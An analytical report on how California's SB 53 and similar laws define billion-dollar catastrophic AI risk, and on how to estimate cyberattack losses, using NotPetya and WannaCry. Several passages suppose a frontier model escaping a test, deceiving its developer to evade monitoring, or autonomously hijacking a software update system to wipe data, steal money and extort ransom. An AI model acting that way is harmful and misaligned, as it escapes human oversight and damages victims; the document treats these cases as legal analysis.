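# Estimating whether AI-enabled cyberattacks would exceed billion-dollar damage thresholds

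## The dollar figures in AI laws and what an estimate must show

Several American laws on artificial intelligence define a catastrophe partly by what it would cost. Most are modeled on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 (Goodwin, 2025). The act took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI systems. Under it, a risk can count as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage (the billion-dollar threshold).

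For cyberattacks, the dollar threshold will often matter more than casualties, because malware can stop work at thousands of firms without injuring anyone. An AI-enabled cyberattack is one that an AI system carries out or helps people carry out. Whether such an attack would pass the threshold depends on which losses the law counts, what comparable attacks have cost, how often losses that large happen without AI, and how much AI adds.

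### SB 53's definition, part by part

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gives the full text in its entry *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk". The act sets the size of the harm, but it doesn't define either adjective or attach a probability to them, so how likely the harm must be is left to judgment. A one-in-ten chance per year of a billion-dollar attack is presumably material, and a one-in-ten-million chance presumably isn't, but the text doesn't draw a line between them. An estimator can supply the probability, but lawyers have to decide whether it is "material".

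The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment of the model, must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a weaker test than being the sole cause. The act has no rule for counting only AI's share of the damage, so on its plain wording, all the damage from an incident counts once the contribution is material. For example, if an attack caused $1.3 billion of damage, mostly through ordinary malware and partly through a frontier model, the full amount would count toward the threshold if the model's contribution was material, and none of it would otherwise.

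To be large enough, the harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or include "damage to, or loss of, property" worth over $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share value does not count.

All the harm must arise from a single incident. Three hundred unrelated ransomware attacks that each cause $5 million in damage would not meet the threshold, even though they total $1.5 billion. The act has no test for telling one incident from several, so this requirement is hard to apply to malware that spreads from firm to firm.

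Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Most AI-enabled cyberattacks would have to qualify under the second item, whose oversight condition may exclude attacks that a human hacker closely directs. The act also excludes three sources of risk: model output that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to it.

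### What depends on the definition

SB 53's duties concern assessment, publication and reporting. The law doesn't forbid models that carry catastrophic risk or make developers pay for the damage if a catastrophe occurs. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Brookings Institution estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

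Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from those duties, but no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and all must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks these rules or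 departs from its own framework. A separate chapter protects employees who report such dangers and applies the same dollar test to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those too small to count as frontier models.

The $1 billion figure is unlikely to change soon. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the dollar figure, and SB 53 does not adjust it for inflation. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, sets up a state scheme for certifying independent AI evaluators. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill adds a chapter to a different code and does not change SB 53's definition.

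### The figures in other laws and bills

New York and Illinois have since adopted California's test. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, repeats it almost word for word, and the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the term "catastrophic risk" as copied from SB 53. New York's first version used the term "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

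The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same two figures and the same three kinds of conduct. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. The audits and the published frameworks start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

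Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the $1 billion threshold but applies it to help with a "cyber weapon" as well as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it attaches no oversight condition to cyber weapons. A human gang whose malware a model helped to write could therefore fall within the federal test and outside California's, although the bill's definitions do not include "cyber weapon". The bill would also write probability into law by having outside assessors judge, for the very largest developers, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The bill's short-term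 prospects are poor. By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses.

The figures in other state bills vary widely. A 2026 bill in the Minnesota Legislature sets its threshold at $1 million, a thousandth of California's. The Michigan Legislature's *Artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act*, as introduced, uses $1 billion and covers cyberattacks even if a model only assists them. A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses the figure to shield developers instead. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had met conditions such as publishing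 a safety protocol. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

California's threshold changed across bills and drafts. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set it at $500 million. An early version of SB 53 used the present $1 billion figure but required more than 100 casualties and referred to damage "to rights in money or property", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Assembly's September 2025 analysis contains the current wording.

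| Law or bill | Status | Deaths or serious injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, damage to or loss of property |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 1, 2027 | More than 50 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027 | More than 50 | Same as California |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | More than 50 | Same as California |
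| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill, as introduced | More than 100 | More than $1 billion, damages to rights in money or property |
| Illinois SB 3444 (liability shield) | Bill, 2026 | 100 or more | More than $1 billion, property damage |
| Minnesota bill | Bill, 2026 | 25 or more, including mental injury | At least $1 million, damages to rights in money or property |

It is worth checking the text of the statutes and bills, because even official summaries contain errors. The Michigan House Fiscal Agency analysis of that state's bill gives the figure as $1.0 million, which is too low by a factor of a thousand. Brookings shortens SB 53's test to fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damages, omitting serious injuries and the word "property".

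### OpenAI's much higher figure

Developers wrote safety frameworks before states required them, and the harms they describe there can be much larger than those in the laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. The dollar amount is at least 200 times California's $1 billion figure, and it covers economic damage of any kind, while California counts only property damage. OpenAI adds that its safeguards address many harms below this level.

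On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The risks it covers include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", wording close to the statute's. The older framework remains the foundation of the company's approach, according to its announcement (OpenAI, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a new version of that framework was in preparation in August, so the dollar figure may change.

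A developer's finding that a model stays below "severe harm" is thus no evidence that the damage would stay below $1 billion. Nor does a high rating show that the damage would exceed that amount. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That rating describes what the model can do, but the cost of an attack also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and how fast the victims recover.

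### The vocabulary of losses

Suppose malware shuts down a chain of cold-storage warehouses for six days. The chain spends $12 million replacing ruined equipment and restoring its data, loses $24 million in profit, and pays $6 million for hired trucks and overtime. The last two sums, $30 million in total, are its *business interruption*, meaning the profit a firm loses and the extra expenses it incurs because it cannot operate. Grocers who rely on the warehouses lose another $38 million in spoiled food and missed profit.

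The *economic loss* is every cost the attack imposes on victims and others, insured or not, and here it totals $80 million. The *insured loss* is the part that insurers pay. The chain's policy pays its maximum of $25 million and the grocers' policies pay $3 million, for a total of $28 million. News reports could put the cost of this attack at $12 million, $28 million, $42 million or $80 million without an arithmetic error.

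Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks, 950 cost $200,000 each, 49 (including the warehouse attack) cost $20 million on average, and one costs $2 billion. The *tail* of such a distribution consists of the rare, very large losses at its upper end. The largest attack accounts for 63 percent of the $3.17 billion total and is the only one above the billion-dollar threshold. Better data on the 950 small attacks would hardly help anyone estimate how often the largest kind occurs.

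### Judging a past attack and forecasting a future one

People who ask whether an AI-enabled attack "would exceed a billion dollars" may be asking whether the damage from a past attack passed that threshold, or how likely it is that a future attack will pass it within some period, such as the next year. Applying SB 53 requires answering both questions, because the duty to report an incident can depend on the first and the risk assessments depend on the second.

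To judge whether a past attack passed the threshold, an analyst adds up the losses. The total has a range of error, and if that range runs from $700 million to $1.6 billion, the analyst can say only that the attack may have passed. Short reporting deadlines make the estimate harder. A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and a developer in New York has 72 hours after it has grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Victims may still be restoring their systems by then, and few will have closed their books, so the first estimate has to rest on rough counts and assumed costs.

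A forecast must give the probability that an attack will pass the threshold within a stated period. Expected loss, the probability of an attack multiplied by the size of the loss, is a poor substitute. A 2 percent chance per year of a $20 billion attack gives an expected loss of $400 million a year, which is below the $1 billion threshold, even though the attack itself would exceed it twenty times over. Ten certain attacks of $300 million each have a combined expected loss of $3 billion, but none of them would pass the threshold.

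The two best-known precedents, WannaCry and NotPetya, date from 2017. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, locked files on computers around the world that May and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software a month later and destroyed data at multinational firms. The usual estimates put its cost in the billions of dollars. Neither attack could be a catastrophic incident under SB 53, because frontier models did not yet exist. They are evidence of how much one piece of malware can cost, and they belong in the *baseline*, the level of risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. A forecast for SB 53 also needs the *uplift*, the increase over that baseline in the number, success or damage of attacks due to AI. The 2017 attacks offer no direct evidence of uplift.

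## Deciding which losses count toward the billion

SB 53 doesn't mention lost profit, ransom or clean-up costs, so anyone estimating damage under the act has to decide whether to include them. That decision can determine whether an attack falls well short of $1 billion or easily passes it.

No court has yet applied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a complaint against OpenAI on November 15, 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). xAI's court fight with the state concerns a different statute (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). SB 53 does not give any agency the power to define "damage" by regulation, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi,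 2026) describes California as still choosing how to implement the law. For now, the evidence on what counts as damage consists of the statute's text, its drafting history and some older insurance rulings.

### What changed between July and September 2025

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed one version of SB 53 on July 16, 2025, and a much narrower version on September 11. The definition in the September version became law.

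| | July 2025 text | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | "damage to rights in money or property" | "damage to, or loss of, property" |
| Grouping | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model can "conduct or assist in" one | The model carries one out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Fall in share value | No exclusion | Excluded |

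Dropping the words "rights" and "money" from the description of the loss looks like a deliberate narrowing, but the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would give a court little help in deciding whether the Legislature intended one. The analysis lists narrower definitions among the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns, but the list doesn't mention the damage phrase. A later page still describes the bill in the old words, "damage to rights in money or property". Either the committee's staff thought the two phrases meant the same thing or nobody updated the paragraph.

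The final act also defines property as "tangible or intangible property", according to the codified text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The July analysis lists no such definition. The addition matters because courts often distinguish tangible property from rights over it. In *Kazi v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (2001), an insurance dispute about the right to use an easement, the California Supreme Court contrasted losses of tangible property with "pure rights in property", which are intangible. Because the definition covers intangible property, it restores much of the coverage lost when "rights" was deleted.

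Another deletion raised the stakes. In July, a developer would have had to report any loss of control of a model that damaged rights in money or property, whatever the amount. Under the final act, loss of control is reportable on that ground only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that costs only money is therefore reportable mainly by way of the billion-dollar threshold. (The other route is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.)

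### Erased data and unusable computers

Most of the relevant case law is about lost data. In November 1999, someone at Ward General Insurance Services apparently pressed the delete key during a database update and erased the records the firm used to service its clients' policies. The firm claimed $53,586.83 for restoring the data and $209,442.80 for lost income and productivity. Its insurer paid $5,000. In *Ward Ins. v. Employers Ins* (2003), the California Court of Appeal held that the insurer owed nothing more, because the policy required a "direct physical loss" and information, which can be erased without damaging the disk that stores it, has no physical existence.

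A federal court in Arizona had reached the opposite conclusion three years earlier. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro*, it held that the loss of data was physical damage to the insured firm's computers, according to For The Defense's *Emerging Law on Electronic Data Insurance* (2010).

*Ward* supports counting erased data under SB 53, though it may appear to do the opposite. The decision depended on the word "physical", which SB 53 doesn't use, and the judges cited several rulings that treated data as intangible property, which SB 53 expressly covers. The cost of restoring data, or of wiping and rebuilding a computer that malware has left unusable, should therefore count on either court's view, because the Arizona court would treat the attack as damage to the machine and the California court would treat it as damage to intangible property.

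The best-known litigation over malware and property insurance followed NotPetya, which infected more than 40,000 machines at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed under 26 "all risks" property policies, which together provided up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Reed Smith's *Lessons from Merck v. ACE* puts the alleged losses at $1.4 billion. By the time the New Jersey Appellate Division decided *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), eight insurers were still disputing about $699 million of cover. The court ruled against them, holding that an exclusion for warlike acts did not apply. The insurers appealed again, and the National Association of Manufacturers filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023), but the parties settled in January 2024 before the higher court ruled.

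Merck's policies defined physical loss or damage to include "any destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data", so its court victory doesn't establish that destroying data is property damage. Covington (2023), the law firm that represented Merck, described the policies as property policies that "expressly cover cyber losses", and Reed Smith reports that nobody disputed the cover for corrupted data. The judges remarked in passing that NotPetya "caused property damage", but only to contrast it with the absence of injuries.

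The policies' structure is more useful here than the verdict. A separate clause, headed "non physical damage", covered lost income and extra expense when a malicious act stopped Merck's computers from working. The drafters evidently doubted that "loss or damage to property" would cover corrupted data or downtime without further wording. SB 53 explicitly includes intangible property but doesn't mention downtime.

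### Stolen money, ransom and clean-up costs

Stolen money should count at face value even though the final text no longer mentions money. The act covers models that commit theft or extortion, and both crimes usually involve taking money, so it would be strange to exclude it. Ransom payments probably count for the same reason, although a developer could argue that the victim chose to pay to avoid a larger loss.

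Only some clean-up costs count as repair. Investigators' fees and staff hours do if their purpose is to restore systems and data to their previous state. Spending that makes systems safer than before is an improvement. Lawyers' fees, fines and letters to customers are neither repair nor lost profit. They don't fit well under any of the three readings below, so an estimator should list them separately and leave them out of the totals.

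### The narrow, middle and broad readings

The *narrow reading* counts only the repair and replacement of property, including data, with stolen money and ransom at face value. Its main support is the wording, which requires a billion dollars "in" damage to property or loss of it. Profit that a firm has not yet earned is hard to describe as property it has lost. Insurance practice also supports this reading, since the business-income form in *Ward* treated lost income as a consequence of property loss, to be covered separately. The Legislature also had a wider phrase before it in July and replaced it. The narrow reading can make the total much smaller. In *Ward*, the repair bill was only 20 percent of the firm's claim.

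The *middle reading* adds the victims' business interruption. The argument is that a firm owns computers to use them, so the profit it loses while they are unusable is part of the measure of the damage. Under Section 5 of the act, in AGORA's copy, courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The judges in *Ward* had no such instruction, and they refused to let public policy widen the cover because an insurance policy is a contract.

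Supporters of the middle reading can also point to the exclusion for falls in share value, since the Legislature would seem to have no reason to exclude a purely financial loss if only repair bills counted. But the Legislature may have added the exclusion because shares are themselves intangible property, in which case even the narrow reading would need it. The committee called the exclusion a clarification, which fits both explanations, and I would not put much weight on it either way.

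The *middle reading* is weakest where nothing is broken.

A firm that shuts down healthy computers as a precaution may lose a lot of profit, but it has no damaged property to attribute that loss to.

The *broad reading* adds losses to suppliers, customers and the public. The act doesn't require that the property belong to the hacked firm, and "arising from" a single incident is a loose causal link. The Assembly committee's synopsis shortens the test to "$1 billion in damage". However, a supplier's missed sale isn't damage to anyone's property, so a court would have to stretch "intangible property" to cover sales the supplier only expected to make. By contrast, if a customer's stock spoils because a hacked warehouse loses its cooling, the stock is lost property and counts under all three readings.

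The narrow reading fits the act's wording best. The middle reading is arguable, and the broad reading would require a court to rely heavily on the instruction to construe the act liberally. Published summaries are closest to the narrow reading. Goodwin paraphrases the test as "property damage", and the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* paraphrases it as "property damages". Neither discusses lost profit, so this is weak support.

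An estimator can often avoid the dispute by calculating the total under all three readings. The choice of reading affects the result only if the narrow total is $1 billion or less and the broad total is above $1 billion. A developer that publishes an assessment should also state which reading it used. The act's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a total is easier to defend when the reading behind it is stated.

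### Whether a person was supervising the model

Some attacks fall outside the act however much damage they cause. Under the July text, assisting in a cyberattack was enough, so the act could have covered an attack in which a gang used a model to help write malware and then released the malware by hand. Under the final text, the model itself must carry out the attack unsupervised. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes this part of the law as covering "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks", and the Center for AI Safety also uses the word "autonomous".

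The act refers to human supervision without requiring that the developer provide it, so a criminal who watches the model and corrects its mistakes is presumably supervising it. Oddly, close supervision by a criminal could therefore keep an attack outside the definition.

Many real attacks would be harder to classify. Suppose a hacker names a target, starts the model and leaves it running. Over two days, the model breaks in, spreads through the network and encrypts the files. Choosing the target was a human intervention, but nobody watched what followed, and a court could treat the attack as unsupervised because of the word "meaningful". The committee's September analysis supports that reading, since it justified the definition partly by models' ability to operate with "minimal or no human prompting". The act's findings also list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers. If the hacker had approved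 each new victim, however, the attack would more likely fall outside the definition.

An attack could also qualify because the model evaded the control of its developer or user, and that provision has no separate oversight condition. It would fit a model that escaped a test and attacked other systems. But the act covers a model that acts alone only if the harm, or the foreseeable risk of it, is also large enough. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover that year's OpenAI hack.

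Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance of autonomy separately. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance per year of an AI-enabled attack that causes more than $1 billion in countable damage, and a quarter of such attacks would run without meaningful human oversight. The chance of an attack that meets both conditions is then 1 percent per year.

### The whole loss or only the part AI added

The material-contribution condition leaves open how much of the loss to count. Suppose an autonomous attack causes $1.2 billion in property damage, and the same malware would have caused $900 million without the model. The attack crosses the threshold if the whole loss counts, but not if only the $300 million uplift from the model does.

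The act's plain wording favors counting the whole loss. The case for counting only the uplift comes from the bill's history. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee's September analysis quotes that advice and presents the definition of catastrophic risk as a response to it.

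Counting the whole loss still seems the better reading. The act already accounts for marginal risk through its exclusions for immaterial contributions and public information, so subtracting the baseline as well would account for it twice. The exclusion for public information also requires a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on it by showing that a rival's model would have supplied the same information.

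Even if the whole loss counts, the uplift is still needed to help judge whether the AI's contribution was material. A court might well accept $300 million out of $1.2 billion as material and reject $5 million. An estimate should therefore give both the total loss and the uplift.

### One flaw used against many victims

Suppose an autonomous model uses one software flaw to break into 400 firms, and each loses $4 million. Together they lose $1.6 billion, but if each break-in is a separate incident, the largest loss from any one incident is $4 million. Under the July text, the break-ins would probably have counted together as a "scheme, or course of conduct". Lawmakers removed those words, which suggests that a shared plan is no longer enough to combine the losses. The vetoed SB 1047 had expressly covered a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

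On the other hand, the act describes the incident by what the model does ("a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following") and doesn't mention the number of victims. One continuous run of the model against 400 firms could therefore be one incident. If the model attacked in three separate waves, of 150, 150 and 100 firms, a court might find three incidents, with losses of $600 million, $600 million and $400 million, each below the billion-dollar threshold.

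Infections by malware that spreads by itself are easier to group into one incident. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and reached at least 64 countries. Thousands of infections from one malicious release look like a single incident, even though the victims have nothing else in common. Attacks by unrelated gangs that happen to use the same flaw are the hardest to group, because a flaw is a weakness in software and not an event.

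A workable test for grouping losses is whether stopping one action, such as releasing a software update or running a model, would have prevented all of them. The act doesn't contain this test, and a court could choose another. An estimator who uses it should explain how they grouped the losses and give the total for each group.

### One attack under all three readings

Suppose a frontier model, acting without human supervision, takes over the update system of a company that makes software for freight depots. It sends out one destructive update, which 900 freight firms install. The update wipes their data and ruins some equipment, and the model steals money from some firms and extorts ransom from others. The economic loss is $1.5 billion.

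| Loss, in millions of dollars | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replacing ruined equipment | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rebuilding systems and restoring data | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Stolen money | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Ransom payments | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Customers' goods spoiled in the depots | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Freight firms' lost profit | – | 470 | 470 |
| Freight firms' hired trucks and overtime | – | 110 | 110 |
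| Suppliers' lost profit | – | – | 160 |
| Customers' lost profit and extra costs | – | – | 190 |
| Costs to public agencies and households | – | – | 70 |
| **Total** | **500** | **1,080** | **1,500** |
| **More than $1 billion?** | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

The middle total exceeds $1 billion by only $80 million, so whether it passes the threshold depends on the estimate of lost profit. If some customers only delayed their shipments, and the freight firms' lost profit was 20 percent lower, at $376 million, the middle total would be $986 million, which is below the threshold. A $2 billion fall in the freight firms' share prices would not change any of the totals.

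Even the broad total of $1.5 billion may not be enough for the attack to qualify. If the malware would have caused $600 million of the loss without the model, the uplift is $900 million, which falls short if only the uplift counts. If the model had instead sent out two updates three weeks apart, causing losses of $900 million and $600 million, a court might treat them as separate incidents, and then neither would pass the threshold. If a criminal had chosen the victims and approved each step, the attack would probably fall outside the cyberattack provision on all three readings.

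## Pricing malware that spreads: NotPetya and WannaCry

Analysts have to build the total for a real attack themselves, because there is no itemized list of losses like the one in the freight example. For malware that spreads to many victims, they usually either add up the losses that victims disclose or make a unit-cost estimate, which multiplies a count of machines, records or firms by an assumed cost for each. NotPetya is the best case for studying the first method because many of its victims were large listed companies. WannaCry's victims disclosed much less, so its totals depend on models and assumed costs.

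### Adding up the disclosed losses

Listed companies generally have to tell shareholders about losses large enough to affect their results, and several of NotPetya's victims did so. Journalists usually quote six amounts: $870 million for Merck, $400 million for the delivery company FedEx, $384 million for the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain, $300 million for the shipping company Maersk, $188 million for the snack maker Mondelez and $129 million for the consumer-goods company Reckitt. They add up to $2.271 billion.

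Other lists give different amounts for the same companies. In the table below, the 2017 figures come from CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* and a year-end review by the Council on Foreign Relations. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) collected the amounts in the middle column from company filings and news reports for *Pirates without Borders*.

| Victim, losses in millions of dollars | Reported in 2017 | Crosignani and colleagues | Usual list |
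|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merck | 310 | 670 | 870 |
| FedEx | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain | – | – | 384 |
| Maersk | 200–300 | 300 | 300 |
| Mondelez | 150 | 180 | 188 |
| Reckitt | – | 117 | 129 |
| Nuance (dictation software) | 68 | 92 | – |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | – | 43 | – |
| WPP (advertising) | – | 15 | – |
| **Total** | **1,028–1,128** | **1,817** | **2,271** |

Merck's loss figure grew the most. In autumn 2017 it was $310 million ($135 million in lost sales and $175 million in other costs). The figure for all of 2017 was $670 million, the commonly cited list of company losses gives $870 million, and Merck's insurance claim was for $1.4 billion.

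The amounts also mix different kinds of loss. Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk had to spend up to $300 million replacing computers and servers. If so, the whole sum would count under the narrow reading. But Crosignani and colleagues describe the same $300 million as lost revenue, the cost of restoring computer systems and other exceptional costs, so only part of it would count. Only two of the eight companies they list have a separate figure for repairs. Mondelez spent $84 million investigating the attack and restoring its networks, or 47 percent of its $180 million loss. Nuance spent $24 million on restoration, or 26 percent of its $92 million loss.

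The rest of Nuance's loss was $68 million in revenue. That overstates its business interruption loss, because a firm that cannot operate also avoids some costs, such as fuel and materials. Sales may also be delayed rather than lost. Beiersdorf said that €35 million of its second-quarter sales had moved to the third quarter, so counting them as lost would overstate the damage. A sum of disclosed losses can therefore be too high for the firms it includes, even though it omits every victim that disclosed nothing.

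### Where the $10 billion came from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion, more than four times the sum of the six disclosures. In February 2018, when the United States blamed Russia for the attack, the White House statement referred only to "billions of dollars in damage". The $10 billion figure became widely known that August through an article by Andy Greenberg in Wired. Greenberg attributed it to a White House assessment and wrote that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, had confirmed it. The article gave no breakdown, so readers can't tell whether the assessment counted only the direct victims' losses or their customers' losses as well.

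Later publications repeated the $10 billion figure without adding evidence for it. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a case study from a US national laboratory, gives it as an estimate. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) attributes it to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A reader who found both could easily mistake them for independent estimates.

This kind of repetition is common. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, gathered 93 estimates of the cost of 24 large cyber events from 20 sources. For ten of the events, he found either a single estimate or several identical ones. He considers the White House figure the most credible for NotPetya. One alternative, $8 billion, came from an off-the-cuff remark he had made at an insurance workshop.

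Early estimates were far lower. Twenty days after the NotPetya attack, on July 17, 2017, the cyber-risk modeling firm Cyence put its cost at $850 million, according to Reuters' *Global cyber attack could spur $53 billion in losses*. By the end of the year, the security company Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion in losses at the companies that had reported them, and its total was still rising, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

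The growth from $850 million to $2.3 billion is unsurprising, given that companies were still closing their books. An analyst with a short reporting deadline who relied on the July estimate would have placed NotPetya below $1 billion. The increase from $2.3 billion to $10 billion is harder to explain, because no new disclosures of that size accompanied it.

### What could fill the gap

The six disclosures leave $7.7 billion of the $10 billion unexplained. Some of that is damage in Ukraine, the intended target, usually put at $560 million, or 0.5 percent of the country's GDP. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traced that figure to the finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, who had called it his "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer argues the true figure could be as low as $200 million.

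In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer could account for about half of the $10 billion:

| Victims | Loss, in billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Merck, from insurance data | 1.7 |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt, Nuance and others | 1.3 |
| FedEx | 1.0 |
| Ukraine, at most | 0.56 |
| Maersk | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **4.9** |

Even this total depends on high figures for Merck and FedEx. A study by the research firm Cyentia also put them above $1 billion each, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but FedEx's own figure was $400 million. With that figure and $870 million for Merck, the total falls to about $3.4 billion.

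Johansmeyer assumes that companies without a published figure lost very little, because a large listed company would have had to disclose a serious loss. That is reasonable for listed companies, but private firms, hospitals and government agencies did not have to disclose their losses. Greenberg said on the podcast Darknet Diaries that the best-known victims were the public companies that had to declare their damages, and that the full list may never be known.

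Still, it would take 1,020 undisclosed victims, with an average loss of $5 million each, to account for the missing $5.1 billion. The podcast's host cited a researcher's count of more than 300 companies brought down in Ukraine, but the $560 million already includes their losses.

### Losses passed on to customers

Losses among the direct victims' customers could more easily account for the gap. When Maersk's ports stopped working and Merck couldn't deliver vaccines, other firms lost money too, but had no reason to report it as cyberattack damage. Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, tried to measure these losses.

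They started with eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, leaving out Saint-Gobain because they had no data on its supply chain before the attack. They used a commercial database of supply relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight. In a difference-in-differences design, they compared the change in each customer's or supplier's profits after the attack with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no link to a victim. The accounts covered 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018.

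The paper illustrates its method with two American makers of medical equipment, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen Marine. Any fall in the first firm's profits relative to the second's after June 2017 is the estimated effect of NotPetya. The design is persuasive because the malware reached its direct victims through Ukrainian tax software, so the exposure of the victims' customers had little to do with how well those customers were run. Their profits had also followed the same trend as the comparison firms' before the attack.

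After the attack, the customers' annual profits, as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points compared with similar firms. The drop was 2.9 points for customers with four or fewer suppliers in the victim's industry, and there was no measurable drop for those with five or more. The study found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. The affected customers used up cash and drew on bank credit but did not cut jobs or investment.

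The study, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023, puts the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight direct victims reported. It describes this estimate as conservative. The first version of the paper gave $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*), and a revision a year later halved that figure.

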